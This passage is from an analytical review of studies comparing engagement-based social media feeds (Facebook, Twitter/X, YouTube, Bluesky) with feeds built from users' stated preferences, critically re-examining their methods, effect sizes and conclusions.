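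Allowing one minute for five films imitates scrolling much better. By the registration's calculation, each new experiment's sample is large enough to reliably detect an extra own-group advantage of 2.1 points, the same as the estimate from experiment 1. If the true effect is nearer the 1.1-point average of the first two experiments, either new experiment could easily miss it. The revision also changed the main outcome from own-group status to the "race and/or gender" of the recommender, which leaves more than one way to define a positive result.

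The registry entry contains no results, and Agan and colleagues' original study is still a 2023 working paper. So far, the laboratory evidence on whether haste increases this bias consists of two experiments, one that found an increase and one that found no effect.

### Two Facebook rankings compared

Agan and colleagues then looked for the same pattern on Facebook by comparing two of its algorithms. News Feed ranked posts, which people react to quickly. People You May Know ranked suggested friends, and adding a friend seems to take more thought. If automatic behaviour biases rankers, News Feed should favour the user's own group more than People You May Know does.

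To check the assumption that people think more about adding a suggested friend than about reacting to a post, the researchers surveyed 300 people about how they make each decision. Respondents reported more deliberation about friends on all nine measures, which included mental effort, reliance on gut feeling and time taken. The gap ranged from 0.05 to 0.53 SD, and was 0.22 SD on a simple average of the measures. By these self-reports, adding a friend is only slightly more deliberate.

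The US audit took place over Zoom in 2020. Each of 662 participants logged in to Facebook, shared a screen and went through the first 60 posts in News Feed with a research assistant. They rated posts from 1 ("can skip") to 7 ("definitely want to see"), while the assistant noted the apparent race of each person who had posted. About 440 of them then did the same for 60 friend suggestions. The researchers repeated the audit in India with about 200 people, defining groups by religion (Hindu or Muslim), which assistants inferred from names.

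In the US, News Feed placed posts by people of the participant's own race 1.2 slots higher on average than equally rated posts by people of another race. Posts rated one standard deviation higher appeared 1.7 slots higher. In People You May Know, own-race suggestions appeared 0.2 slots lower, a difference indistinguishable from zero. The results in India were similar, with gaps of 1.1 slots in News Feed and 0.2 in friend suggestions. However, own-religion posts in India were only 0.7 percentage points more likely to be among the first ten in the feed, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

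Finding a bias in one product and none in the other is weaker evidence than finding that the two differ, and the paper doesn't report a test of the difference. A rough one is possible by treating the published estimates as independent:

| | News Feed gap (slots) | Friend suggestions gap | Difference | Approximate standard error |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| US | 1.2 | −0.2 | 1.4 | 0.3 |
| US, reweighted to match the population | 1.2 | 0.4 | 0.8 | 0.6 |
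| India | 1.1 | 0.2 | 1.0 | 0.5 |

The difference in the US sample is very unlikely to be due to chance, but most of that sample were women and the average age was about 27. When the researchers reweighted it to resemble the US population, the News Feed gap remained but the contrast with friend suggestions became uncertain. The contrast in the Indian sample is of borderline statistical significance. The audits therefore provide stronger evidence of a modest own-group bias in News Feed than of a difference between News Feed and friend suggestions, on which the argument about automatic behaviour depends.

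### Other explanations for the gap

News Feed and People You May Know differ in much more than how quickly people respond to them. News Feed ranks posts by existing contacts, while People You May Know ranks possible new contacts. News Feed can use years of messages, comments and visits between two friends, and these may be entirely deliberate. People often have closer ties within their own racial or religious group, so an algorithm that favours close friends would favour posts from a user's own group even if no user ever clicked hastily.

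Agan and colleagues address part of this. Facebook may know which friends are relatives, and relatives are usually of the same race, so the researchers asked 120 participants how they knew the person behind each post. Among posts by people outside the family, own-race posts still ranked about 1.2 slots higher. Participants also rated how well they knew each person, from 1 to 7, but the published check separates only family from everyone else. Adding closeness to the regression would test this explanation better, and the researchers appear to have the data to do it.

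On average, participants rated own-race and other-race posts almost identically, which Agan and colleagues take as evidence that the ranker had learned a bias its users didn't consciously hold. But participants rated their friends' posts in front of a research assistant, and some may have given the answers they thought were socially acceptable.

The researchers reply that participants didn't know the study was about race. They asked 50 participants what they thought the study's purpose was, and none mentioned race or bias. They also argue that hiding a preference would have required keeping a running tally of ratings for each group over 60 posts, and that any urge to look good should have affected the friend suggestions as well.

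The first reply is fairly convincing. The second is less so, because people could hide a preference by being slightly generous to each out-group friend, without keeping a tally. The third fails because the assistants asked a different question about friend suggestions, "How familiar are you with this person", which people have little reason to answer dishonestly. This difference also weakens the comparison between the two products. The News Feed result adjusts for how much people wanted to see a post, but the People You May Know result adjusts only for familiarity, so those suggestions could depart from users' wishes in ways the audit could not detect.

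For about 100 participants, the researchers also recorded the last ten posts they had liked, reacted to or commented on. Own-race friends accounted for 44.7% of the posts participants most wanted to see, 50.5% of the first ten in the feed and 59.9% of recent interactions. The paper presents this as an example of the double penalty outside the laboratory, but its summary statistics make the rise look smaller. Among posts written by people, not companies, own-race friends wrote 60% of everything recorded and about 63% of the first ten. The 50.5% figure seems to include company posts in the total. If so, participants may have interacted with own-race friends about as often as those friends appeared in their feeds.

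The News Feed tilt still appears to be real, since it was similar in two countries with different social divisions and persisted across several changes of method. Its cause is much less certain, and it may not extend to other kinds of group, since an audit of Twitter found a conflicting pattern for political in-groups.

### Correcting for automatic behaviour

Agan and colleagues propose two ways for a platform to correct its rankings. The simpler is to ask a small sample of users to rate particular posts, learn which kinds of post get more clicks than their ratings would predict, and adjust the scores of similar posts for everyone. The platform wouldn't need to know anyone's race, because the correction would use the same features that allowed the ranker to become biased.

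The other method relies on some behaviours being more automatic than others, and needs no ratings of posts. In a survey of 576 adults, the researchers found large differences in how carefully people said they considered actions such as scrolling past a post, liking it and commenting on it. A platform could measure how the bias changes as behaviours become less automatic, and extend the trend to estimate what people would do with full deliberation.

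Suppose out-group posts lose 4 percentage points in likes and 2 in comments, and surveys suggest that commenting is half as automatic as liking. A straight line through these two points reaches zero penalty at zero automaticity, so the platform would treat all 4 points as bias. If commenting were only a quarter less automatic than liking, the same method would imply that people prefer out-group posts by 4 points when they choose deliberately. The result depends heavily on survey measures of how much thought people put into liking and commenting.

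The method also assumes that more deliberate signals are closer to what people want. The study of X users described earlier is evidence against this, because it found the clearest mismatch in replies. On that evidence, a platform that relied on replies because they are deliberate could move further from what its users endorse.

### Clicks aimed at the ranker

People also use deliberate signals to influence what comes next, which is another problem with these signals. The music-player experiment by Cen and colleagues, which analyzed data from 657 people, also included a group that was told nothing about how the algorithm learned. Compared with this group, people told that the algorithm learned from likes and dislikes pressed those two buttons 2.9 more times on average. People told that it learned from listening time pressed them 3.0 fewer times, although their instructions hadn't mentioned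 the buttons.

Cen and colleagues take the drop as a sign that participants weren't just doing what the researchers seemed to want. But a cooperative participant might also stop pressing buttons that apparently didn't matter, so the drop isn't decisive. The effect of promising personal recommendations is better evidence, because each person saw only one version of the study's purpose and neither version hinted at which behaviour counted. People who expected recommendations pressed like or dislike 3.6 more times, skipped 3.0 more songs within five seconds and made 6.9 more clicks on the player's other controls. They also spent less time on each song, which resembles the trade-off in Shirali's model.

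One result fits the strategic account less well. If people press buttons to improve their own recommendations, the description of the algorithm should most affect those who expect to receive recommendations, but the researchers found no clear sign of this. They suggest that people already assume from experience that likes matter most, and so press "like" more whenever they expect recommendations. Habit or a wish to be helpful could also explain part of the response.

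The survey's estimate that nearly half of participants try to steer real platforms is uncertain. Cen and colleagues had ChatGPT classify the written answers in ten separate sessions, and the share it labeled strategic had a standard deviation of 19 percentage points. The answers themselves are more informative. One participant clicked "like" on a Blink-182 song they hated, hoping to hear similar punk bands. Another leaves unwanted YouTube videos playing and walks out of the room, so that the algorithm can't predict what to show.

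These two cases involve calculation rather than impulse or sincere preference. The evidence for such calculation is strongest for likes and quick skips. Telling people that listening time mattered made them vary it slightly more from song to song, but the change was not significant after correction for multiple comparisons. Passive viewing may therefore remain more automatic and less calculated than liking. This complicates any correction based on differences between signals. A listener who wants more punk might like a punk song they hate after playing it only briefly, and a platform that trusted the more deliberate signal would wrongly conclude that they loved the song.

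## Trial feeds built from what people say they want

If a like can be impulsive, sincere or tactical, a platform could instead ask people what they want to see. Several research teams have built recommendations from people's answers and compared them with an alternative. These trials relate mainly to claim 4, that users would be better off if feeds followed what they endorse. Most of the trials didn't use an engagement-based ranking as the alternative, which limits what they can show about that claim.

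### What people actually and ideally want to read

Khambatta, Mariadassou and colleagues (2023) ran the largest trial, with 6,488 online participants, and reported it in *Tailoring recommendation algorithms to ideal preferences makes users better off*. They distinguished people's "actual" preferences, such as a pull towards political clickbait, from their "ideal" preferences, the ones they would like to have, such as a taste for balanced reporting.

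They first collected training data from 898 other people, who each looked at 52 social media posts linking to news articles. For each post, these people rated, on 100-point scales, how likely they were to read the article straight away and to save it for later. They also answered two questions: "How much do you ACTUALLY want to read this article?" and "How much would you IDEALLY want to read this article?"

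The trial measured both kinds of preference by asking people, so in this report's terms it compared two stated preferences. The "actual" preference stood in for the behaviour that a platform would record.

The researchers then picked ten of the 52 articles as possible recommendations, based on the size of the gap between the two answers. For each of the ten, they trained two random forests, the type of model that Agan and colleagues used. One predicted how much a person would actually want to read the article, and the other predicted how much she would ideally want to read it. Both used only her "read now" and "save for later" ratings of the other 42 articles.

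Participants in the main experiment rated those 42 articles, and the models predicted their preferences for the ten they hadn't seen. The researchers randomly assigned each person to receive the article with the highest predicted actual preference, the one with the highest predicted ideal preference, or one of the ten at random. Participants rated the recommendation and said how much they would pay per month for the service. They then chose between reading the recommended article and reading one drawn at random from the ten. Whatever they chose, everyone read the recommended article and answered more questions.

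Both personalised versions beat the random one on every measure. The two models picked the same article for many people, so the main comparison covers only the 2,504 people for whom they picked different ones. The table gives average scores on seven-point scales unless marked otherwise. The last column converts the published test statistics into standard deviations, assuming the two groups were equal in size.

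| | "Actual" article | "Ideal" article | Difference (SD) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Chose to read it | 52% | 40% | −12 points |
| Enjoyed reading it | 4.02 | 3.52 | −0.26 |
| Liked reading it | 4.12 | 3.77 | −0.18 |
| Felt better off after reading it | 3.20 | 3.91 | 0.37 |
| Expected the recommendation to make them better off | 3.37 | 4.06 | 0.36 |
| Felt the company had their best interest at heart | 3.43 | 4.00 | 0.32 |
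| Found the recommendation helpful | 3.83 | 4.32 | 0.25 |
| Felt their time was well spent | 3.87 | 4.26 | 0.20 |
| Would pay per month | $1.84 | $2.19 | 0.10 |
| Would use the service again | 3.30 | 3.48 | 0.09 |

People were less likely to choose the "ideal" article and enjoyed it less, but they were more likely to say it had done them good. This is fairly strong evidence for claim 1, that engagement and stated preference diverge, at least for articles selected because the two differed on them. It provides little evidence on whether automatic behaviour is the cause (claim 2), since participants considered one article per page and moved a slider.

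The effects are small to moderate, and would be smaller when averaged across all users. If the three groups were about equal in size, the two models recommended different articles to roughly 58% of people. The rest would have got the same article either way, so switching everyone from "actual" to "ideal" recommendations would have raised the average "better off" score by about 0.2 SD. The recommendations would probably have differed less often if the articles hadn't been selected for large gaps.

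The willingness-to-pay result is weaker than it sounds, because the difference was 35 cents a month, with an uncertainty range of about 8 to 62 cents, and nobody had to pay. Khambatta and colleagues capped answers at $15, and almost half of the participants in their pilot study said they would pay nothing.

One of their eleven predictions failed. They had expected people given the "actual" article to be more interested in reading similar ones in future, but found no difference. Among people who had chosen not to read the recommended article, those given the "ideal" one were more willing to read something similar afterwards. A platform would not detect this if it never showed them the "ideal" article.

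### How well the "actual" version stands in for engagement

The 12-point difference in choices suggests that the "actual" model captured some of what drives clicks, but it was probably a weak version of an engagement-based ranker. Khambatta and colleagues checked their models on the 448 people in the training data who would have received different recommendations from the two. These people's ideal preference was 15 points higher for the "ideal" article than for the "actual" one, while their actual preference was only 4 points lower. The "ideal" model's recommendations therefore matched what people said they actually wanted almost as well as the "actual" model's did.

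A commercial ranker with years of data on someone's behaviour might find far more tempting articles. Khambatta and colleagues expect better models to produce larger effects than theirs. That is plausible, but the losses in clicks and enjoyment could grow along with the gains.

The choice counted as a click also differed from an ordinary click. Participants had just been asked whether the recommendation would make them better off, which may have made them more reflective, and the alternative was an unknown article. Someone on a phone can scroll past an article in a second and find another.

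Khambatta and colleagues had everyone read the recommended article so that the ratings wouldn't come only from willing readers. The advantages of the "ideal" article didn't depend significantly on whether people had chosen it. But 60% of the people offered one would have passed it up, which matters for welfare because an article can't do much good to someone who doesn't read it.

A rough calculation shows how much this could change the result. Suppose the lowest point on the scale means no benefit, people who choose an article rate it like everyone else, and people who decline it get nothing. On the "better off" question, the average benefit is then 0.52 × 2.20, or 1.14 points, for the "actual" article and 0.40 × 2.91, or 1.16, for the "ideal" article. On "time well spent", the "actual" article scores higher, 1.49 to 1.30. Survey scales don't really support this kind of arithmetic, and the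 time saved by skipping an article has some value too. Still, most of the "ideal" article's advantage could disappear once people are free to ignore it, which is the problem Anwar and colleagues raised with their model of enrichment and temptation.

### Approving of what sounds worthwhile

Someone who has just said she would ideally read about personal finance has a reason to approve of an article on it, because disapproving would make her look inconsistent. If the trial had worked this way, its main result would be close to a tautology.

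Participants in the main experiment never stated their ideals, because the models had learned about ideals from the 898 people in the training study. The closest they came was saying which articles they would save for later. That could carry some of the same pressure as stating ideals, since people often save articles they feel they should read.

The "ideal" model was more likely to recommend personal finance tips, and the "actual" model was more likely to recommend a story about a paternity scandal. Most people know which of these is supposed to be good for them. They could still give the finance article a higher "better off" score for that reason alone, whether or not they learned anything from it.

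Some of the results fit this explanation. Reading the article hardly changed the gap in "better off" scores, which was 0.69 points before and 0.71 after. Participants may have predicted the benefit accurately, or they may have judged the type of article both times. The effects are also smaller for questions less related to self-improvement, falling from 0.37 SD for feeling better off to 0.09 SD for wanting to use the service again.

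People's ideals may also have been fairly similar. In the training data, choosing an article for each person raised the average ideal preference by only 3 points over giving everyone the single most idealised article. Personalising raised the average actual preference by nearly 7 points. This difference would be expected if the ideal answers partly reflected a shared idea of what a sensible person reads.

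The enjoyment scores count against the simplest form of this objection, that participants just wanted to praise the respectable article. They could have also said they enjoyed it, but they said the opposite, so they seem to have separated pleasure from benefit when they answered. The trial lacks a measure of benefit that doesn't depend on how the article sounds. For example, the researchers could have asked again a week later or checked whether readers of the finance tips had used any of them.

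### Ranking a real feed by values

Jahanbakhsh and colleagues used posts from people's own X feeds, which is much more realistic than using ten news articles. They asked users about their general values and used software to apply the answers to each post, whereas Milli and colleagues had asked users about individual tweets.

They took their list of 19 values, which includes caring, tradition, achievement and pleasure, from the psychologist Shalom Schwartz, whose theory also describes which values tend to conflict. GPT-4o, a language model, scored every post from 0 to 6 on each value, and each user had a weight between −1 and 1 for each value. The feed sorted posts by the weighted sum of their value scores, much as an engagement-based ranker sorts them by a weighted sum of predicted behaviours. For example, if a user gives caring a weight of 1, achievement a weight of −0.5 and all other values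 a weight of 0, a post that scores 4 on both caring and achievement gets 2 points, while a post that scores 4 on caring and 0 on achievement gets 4.

In the first experiment, 141 people filled in a 57-item questionnaire about their values. The researchers collected up to about 270 posts at a time from each person's "For You" feed and made two feeds of twenty posts. One showed the top posts in X's order, and the other showed the top posts for one value the person held strongly. Participants saw the two feeds side by side without labels and were asked which had more content reflecting that value. They were right in 76.1% of trials, compared with the 50% expected from guessing. The rate was about 90% for caring but 47% for avoiding upsetting other people.

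In the second experiment, 250 people set the weights themselves with sliders. They then recognised their own feed 63.4% of the time overall, with a rate of 72.6% if they had moved one slider and 61.5% if they had moved several.

These results show that the method works technically, because people's settings change the feed in ways they can often see. But people can recognise a feed without preferring it or benefiting from it. The main task asked participants to identify the value-ranked feed, with a 50-cent bonus for doing so in all four trials, and didn't ask which feed they would rather read. Jahanbakhsh and colleagues acknowledge that recognition doesn't capture every form of alignment, and that a single session can't show whether people would choose such feeds over time.

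The researchers also compared the two orderings for the 47 people who could move all 19 sliders. The average rank correlation was 0.06, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relationship. They conclude that current ranking algorithms don't reflect the values users want to see.

The near-zero correlation between X's ranking and the ranking by stated values is weak evidence about what users want, since sorting the same posts alphabetically would probably also give a correlation near zero. X had also already selected every post in the comparison, and the order of those posts wouldn't reveal whether its algorithm had favoured ones that suited a user's values. The correlation does show that ranking by stated values would change these feeds a great deal, so a trial that measured how people fared with the re-ranked feeds would have a difference to detect.

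### Asking better questions

Sliders rely on people knowing what they want and being able to express it in the terms offered. In *Social Media Feed Elicitation*, Popowski, Wu and colleagues (2026) tested whether an interview would help. Each of their 400 participants picked a type of feed, such as sports news or light humour, and wrote a short description of the posts it should contain. A chatbot then interviewed a randomly chosen half. The other half wrote a second description, with instructions to consider the purpose of the feed, its topics, how they wanted to feel and what to avoid.

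The chatbot asked about the purpose of the feed, its topics, and then the qualities of a good post. One participant had asked for news about "my community", so the chatbot asked which region that meant and added the answer, northeast Ohio, to the specification. A language model used each description to filter and rank a fixed collection of up to 20,000 posts from Bluesky, a social network that lets users build their own feeds. Participants then compared the feed from their first description with the feed from the second stage.

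| | Preferred the second feed | No preference | Preferred the first feed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Chatbot interview | 48% | 23% | 29% |
| Written instructions | 33% | 37% | 28% |

The preference for interview-built feeds was statistically reliable, unlike the preference for feeds built with written instructions. People liked 56% of the posts in the interview-built feeds and disliked 22%, compared with 50% and 28% in the feeds built from their first descriptions.

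The baseline in this trial was the participant's own short description. The result shows that stated preferences depend on how someone asks for them. A person's first answer can leave out things she cares about, and a list of reminders may not be enough to bring them out. The 48% figure doesn't mean that people prefer stated-preference feeds to the ones platforms give them, because nobody in the trial saw an engagement-based feed.

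The interview may also have created some of the preferences it recorded. Popowski and colleagues report that participants often repeated the chatbot's suggestions, sometimes by copying and pasting them, and acknowledge that people form preferences partly during such a conversation. Interviewed participants also rated the feeds built from their first descriptions lower than the other group rated theirs. The interview seems to have made people more demanding, so part of its advantage may come from making the first feed look worse.

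The worry that people will approve of their own stated wishes applies more directly here than in Khambatta and colleagues' trial, because participants judged feeds built from what they had said a few minutes earlier. The researchers hid which feed was which and randomised their order, but note that some participants may have guessed, and may have favoured the one they had worked harder on.

Nearly three in ten people preferred the feed they had specified less carefully, so a more considered statement may not always produce a better feed. Some participants found the interview-built feed repetitive and preferred the broader mix from their first description. In other cases, the interview-based specification ruled out so many posts that irrelevant ones filled the gap. One person who had asked for *Star Wars* posts both times got more of them from the short description.

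### Curating for somebody else

Kim, Buntain and Ciampaglia (2026), in *Understanding the Gap Between Stated and Revealed Preferences in News Curation*, had 20 American social media users aged 19 to 24 arrange feeds by hand. The participants' feeds differed more from an engagement ranking than randomly ordered feeds did. This suggests a gap between engagement and endorsement, but the study's design limits what it can show.

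The researchers first surveyed people to find those whose behaviour and stated wishes differed. Respondents had one minute to scroll through eight real Facebook posts and react to them. They then divided ten coins among eight other posts of the same types, according to how much similar content they wanted in an ideal news feed. Four of the eight types, including conspiracy theories and highly partisan pages, counted as low quality. A respondent's behaviour and wishes counted as different if she engaged with a low-quality post but gave its type at most one coin.

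Kim and colleagues excluded the four people who showed no gap. They explain that earlier research had established that gaps exist, and that they wanted to learn how people understand them. This is reasonable for an interview study, but it means the sample can't provide independent evidence that the gap is common.

Before the exclusion, 34 of the 38 eligible respondents had a gap, but the definition of a gap was loose. Ten coins spread evenly over eight posts come to 1.25 each, so someone who gave a partisan post one coin gave it nearly an average share. If she had also reacted just once to a similar post, that counted as a conflict between what she did and what she wanted.

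The 20 people who completed interviews each curated a feed for an invented character. They chose a 24-year-old liberal activist, an undecided 18-year-old "free thinker" or a 21-year-old conservative, described the values that should guide that character's feed, then ranked or discarded 15 posts to match. Kim and colleagues used invented characters to reduce the pressure to look good, since participants wouldn't have to defend their own tastes. But deciding what an invented character ought to see is a different task from deciding what one wants to see oneself. Eleven participants mentioned trustworthiness or accuracy as a guiding value, and only five mentioned entertainment.

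The comparison feed sorted the same 15 posts by the total engagement they had received on Facebook. The curated feeds were about 0.67 SD less similar to this order than random feeds were, on a measure that gives more weight to the top of a list. This order ranks posts by overall popularity and is the same for everyone, whereas a platform would predict how a particular user would respond. The researchers had also included contrasting high- and low-quality sources in the collection. If the low-quality posts happened to be the popular ones, sorting by quality would produce a feed less similar to the popularity order than a random feed would be.

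Most participants said they found the curated feeds more satisfying, but they had just spent part of an hour-long interview making them. Four participants produced feeds close to the engagement ranking. Two did so on purpose, reasoning as a company that wants to keep its users would. The other two meant to build educational and trustworthy feeds but didn't know which sources were reliable, and picked attention-grabbing posts instead. This is a problem for any feed that relies on people's own judgements of quality, because a person can want accurate news and still choose the wrong posts.

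### Longer trials on live platforms

All four trials measured responses within a single session. Two smaller studies followed people for longer and used live platforms. Barua, Wang and Zhang (2026), in *Compass*, tested a browser extension on YouTube Shorts in up to five half-hour sessions over ten days. El Malki, Monroy-Hernández and colleagues (2025), in *Bonsai*, observed people building their own Bluesky feeds over several weeks.

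| Study | Participants | Comparison | Exposure | Content | Main outcome |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Khambatta and colleagues | 6,488 | "Ideal" and "actual" wants, both stated | One article | Ten news articles | Choice to read; ratings of benefit |
| Jahanbakhsh and colleagues | 141 and 250 | Value ranking and X's ranking | One session | Posts from users' own X feeds | Recognising the value-ranked feed |
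| Popowski and colleagues | 400 | Second description and short first description | One session, 40 posts | Fixed set of Bluesky posts | Preferred feed; ratings of posts |
| Kim and colleagues | 20 | Hand-made feed and popularity order | One interview, 15 posts | Facebook posts, for an invented person | Similarity of the rankings; comments |
| Barua and colleagues | 15 | Full and reduced versions of the extension | Up to 2.5 hours over ten days | Live YouTube Shorts | Share of wanted videos; ratings |
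| El Malki and colleagues | 15 | None | Several weeks | Live Bluesky posts | Interviews |

The largest trial gave each participant a single article, and the two trials with the longest exposure had 15 participants each. Only Jahanbakhsh and colleagues used a live platform's own ranking as the comparison, and their main outcome was recognition.

In the YouTube trial, participants wrote down what they wanted to see more of or avoid, and the extension simulated viewing behaviour to steer YouTube's algorithm. Eight people had the full version, which also inserted some videos directly and kept adjusting the feed in the background. It prompted them as they scrolled, for instance by asking whether a video matched one of their wishes. The other seven had a reduced version, so they had to remember to revise their wishes and start most adjustments themselves. Together they made one revision during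 the trial, and one person forgot the extension existed.

With the full version, 49.3% of the videos matched what people had said they wanted more of, and those videos took up 58.7% of viewing time. With the reduced version, the figures were 20.3% and 21.0%. Wanted videos therefore got at least their proportional share of viewing time in both groups. If impulses had pulled people strongly away from what they said they wanted, we would expect them to have skipped those videos or cut them short. This is only weak evidence against a sharp conflict between stated wishes and viewing time, because the sample is tiny and people who know that researchers are watching may behave better than usual.

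A feed with more than twice as much wanted content didn't clearly make people feel that their time was better spent. The group with the full version gave higher ratings, but the difference could have been due to chance. With groups of eight and seven people, a trial can reliably detect only differences of about 1.5 SD or more. Khambatta and colleagues found an effect of 0.2 SD on time well spent, and detecting an effect that small would take about 800 people. The full version did make people feel more in control of their feeds, by a statistically significant margin.

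In the Bluesky study, participants described what they wanted in ordinary language, and a language model turned this into sources, filters and ranking rules that they could edit. They reported finding new material and avoiding irrelevant or toxic posts, but building a feed took more effort than they were used to. Some enjoyed the work and others struggled with it. El Malki and colleagues see promise in feeds that combine stated intentions with engagement. The study had no comparison group, so it can't show whether self-built feeds made people better off than engagement-based ones.

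## Audits of Twitter and X against what users say

Few of the trials compared against a live platform's own feed, so they don't show how far such a feed departs from what users say they want. Two audits measured this for Twitter and X. Milli and colleagues asked users about individual tweets in February 2023, and Epstein and colleagues asked users about their values in the autumn of 2024. Both found a mismatch, which was clearest for political tweets in the first audit and for Democrats in the second.

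### Ten tweets from each feed

Milli and colleagues recruited 806 Americans through CloudResearch Connect, a website that pays people for online tasks. All said they used Twitter at least a few times a week and followed at least 50 accounts. Each installed a browser extension that covered the page while it copied the first ten tweets of the personalised feed. At the same time, the researchers fetched the ten newest tweets from the reverse-chronological feed. They left out advertisements and private tweets. People could take part up to four times over about two weeks, and the final data contain 1,730 pairs of feeds.

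The researchers mixed the two sets of tweets in random order and asked the same questions about each tweet. Participants rated how angry, anxious, happy and sad the author seemed, and how much of each emotion they felt themselves. If they judged a tweet to be about a political or social issue, they also placed it on a scale from far left to far right and reported whether it made them feel better or worse about each side. For tweets that leaned left or right, they marked whether the author was hostile to the other side, which could be the participant's own.

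Participants also gave a stated preference for each tweet by answering yes, no or indifferent when asked whether they wanted to see tweets like it. The effect sizes in the last two rows are based on the average of these answers, with yes as 1, indifferent as 0 and no as −1.

| | Reverse-chronological feed | Twitter's algorithm | Effect (SD) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Tweets expressing at least slight anger | 18% | 26% | 0.47 |
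| Tweets that made the reader at least slightly angry | 15% | 20% | 0.27 |
| Tweets hostile to the opposing side | 9% | 12% | 0.24 |
| All tweets: wanted / unwanted | 63% / 13% | 65% / 13% | 0.06 |
| Political tweets: wanted / unwanted | 60% / 16% | 56% / 22% | −0.18 |

The algorithm amplified anger and hostility. Among political tweets, 62% of those it selected expressed some anger, compared with 52% in the chronological feed. After reading the algorithm's tweets, people felt slightly worse about the opposing side (by 0.17 SD) and slightly better about their own (by 0.08 SD). Using GPT-4 to label the same tweets for emotion and hostility gave broadly similar results, so the pattern doesn't depend on how sensitive the readers were.

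Milli and colleagues expected the algorithm's tweets to leave readers happier and less angry, anxious or sad, because platforms test their rankers for retention and pleasant feeds should bring people back. Readers did feel slightly happier, but they also felt slightly angrier, more anxious and sadder.

Someone scrolling would see a smaller increase in anger than 0.47 SD suggests, because that figure is measured against the spread between people's averages over a whole feed, and averages vary less than single tweets do. Measured against the spread of single tweets, the increase is about 0.2 SD, or roughly one extra angry tweet in every thirteen.

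### What users wanted

Users rated the algorithm's tweets slightly higher overall than the chronological ones, but rated its political tweets lower. The paper's abstract gives only the political result.

Since political tweets made up a similar share of both feeds, the algorithm must have done better on non-political tweets. If about a quarter of the tweets were political, as the other figures roughly imply, unwanted tweets fell from about 12% to 10% of the non-political ones. So someone who uses Twitter for basketball and video games would probably have found the algorithm a modest improvement.

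Even in politics, people wanted more than half of the tweets the algorithm chose and rejected about a fifth. This supports claim 1, that engagement and stated preference diverge, but only for political content and by about six percentage points of unwanted tweets. It doesn't suggest that people broadly dislike their feeds.

Twitter's internal experiments had found that people spend more time on the platform with engagement-based ranking than with a chronological feed. Milli and colleagues conclude that the algorithm caters to revealed preferences and not to stated ones, particularly in politics. That is a fair reading for political tweets, but for tweets in general, users' ratings, like time spent, favour the engagement-based feed, if only slightly.

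The order of the questions may have widened the political gap. If participants answered in the order the paper lists, they considered whether a political tweet was hostile and how angry it made them just before saying whether they wanted more like it. They answered the same questions about both feeds, but the earlier questions would have lowered ratings most for angry tweets, which the algorithm showed more often.

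### What the chronological feed contains

The reverse-chronological feed is a sensible baseline because Twitter users could switch to it, but it isn't a neutral sample of what people follow because accounts that post all day take up much of it. Reuters and *The New York Times* each appeared more than 500 times in the chronological feeds that Milli and colleagues collected. The algorithm showed *The New York Times* 135 times and Reuters very rarely. Tweets in the chronological feed also had nearly four times as many links on average as those in the algorithmic feed. Headlines probably express less anger than most conversation, so some of the measured amplification may reflect an unusually unemotional baseline.

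The chronological feed also had a larger share of tweets from accounts participants followed, at 69% compared with 57% in the algorithmic feed. The other 31% of chronological tweets were presumably mostly retweets. Part of the difference in anger could therefore come from adding strangers' posts, and part from reordering posts by people the user chose to follow. The main comparison doesn't separate these two effects.

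Tweets by Elon Musk, who owned the company, appeared 151 times in the chronological feeds and 1,387 times in the algorithm's, about 8% of everything the algorithm showed in its top tens. During the fieldwork, the technology newsletter Platformer alleged that Twitter had written code to boost his tweets, which Musk denied. If Platformer was right, some of what the audit attributes to engagement-based ranking was a decision by the company. Repeating the comparison without his tweets would show how much they affect the results.

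More than three-quarters of the participants leaned left, and the sample was younger than Twitter's American users as a whole. This matters most for the political results.

### A feed rebuilt from the answers

Milli and colleagues also simulated a feed based on users' stated preferences. They pooled each person's tweets from both feeds, scored them by stated preference, and kept the ten with the highest scores, breaking ties at random. The pool usually contained about 18 tweets because the two feeds shared an average of 2.35.

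A smaller version shows how this works. Suppose a Democrat has six tweets in her pool and three places in her feed.

| Tweet | Source | Wants more like it? | Score |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A friend's holiday photo | Chronological | Yes | 1 |
| A recipe video | Algorithm | Yes | 1 |
| A Democrat mocking Republican voters | Algorithm | Yes | 1 |
| A Republican's calm case for a tax cut | Chronological | Indifferent | 0 |
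| A headline about train delays | Chronological | Indifferent | 0 |
| A Republican mocking Democratic voters | Algorithm | No | −1 |

The algorithm had shown her the recipe and both mocking tweets. The stated-preference feed keeps the recipe and the Democrat's mocking tweet, but replaces the Republican's with the holiday photo. That leaves one hostile tweet instead of two, and it attacks Republicans. Neither feed includes the calm case for a tax cut.

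The real data followed much the same pattern. The simulated feed contained less anger, sadness and anxiety, more happiness, and less partisan and hostile content than the algorithm's feed. However, almost all of the drop in partisanship and hostility came from removing tweets by the reader's political opponents and attacks on the reader's own side. Attacks on the other side were about as common in both feeds. The simulated feed also did not significantly change how readers felt about either side.

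A stated-preference feed of this kind would therefore be more pleasant to read, but most of the hostility it removes is hostility its reader objects to. This is discouraging for anyone who hopes such feeds will reduce political conflict.

When Milli and colleagues broke ties in favor of less hostile tweets instead of at random, the feed contained far less hostility and no longer increased readers' exposure to their own side. If the feed in the example had only two places for the three tweets tied at 1, this rule would keep the photo and the recipe.

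Tie-breaking could have a large effect because the answers were so coarse. People wanted nearly two-thirds of the tweets they saw, or about eleven out of a pool of 18, so the average person wanted more tweets than there were places in the simulated feed. For many users, the feed was therefore a random selection from the tweets they had accepted, and it mostly filtered out unwanted tweets rather than ranking wanted ones. A finer scale might produce a different feed, since someone may accept both a jibe at her opponents and a holiday photo but care much more about the photo.

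The conclusions are also limited because the pool of tweets was small and the algorithm had picked about half of it. Users might welcome civil tweets from the other side, as Milli and colleagues point out, but the pool may have contained few of them. A platform could search thousands of posts, but it would have to predict people's answers from scarce survey data, whereas the simulation used the answers themselves.

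The researchers hadn't committed to this exploratory analysis before collecting the data. No one read the resulting feed. Participants judged tweets one at a time, and had to read even those they would normally have scrolled past. This could exaggerate the harm of an unpleasant tweet that most people would skip, or miss the harm of one that somebody would brood over. Milli and colleagues found similar results with the first five tweets and the first ten, which eases concerns about how far people scroll but not about forced reading. The simulated feed satisfies stated preferences better by construction, so it can't test claim 4, that people would be better off with it.

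### In-group bias in opposite directions

Agan and colleagues' Facebook audit suggested that following users' ratings would reduce favouritism towards their own race or religion. In the Twitter simulation, however, following users' answers increased favouritism towards their own political side, because it removed posts from political opponents.

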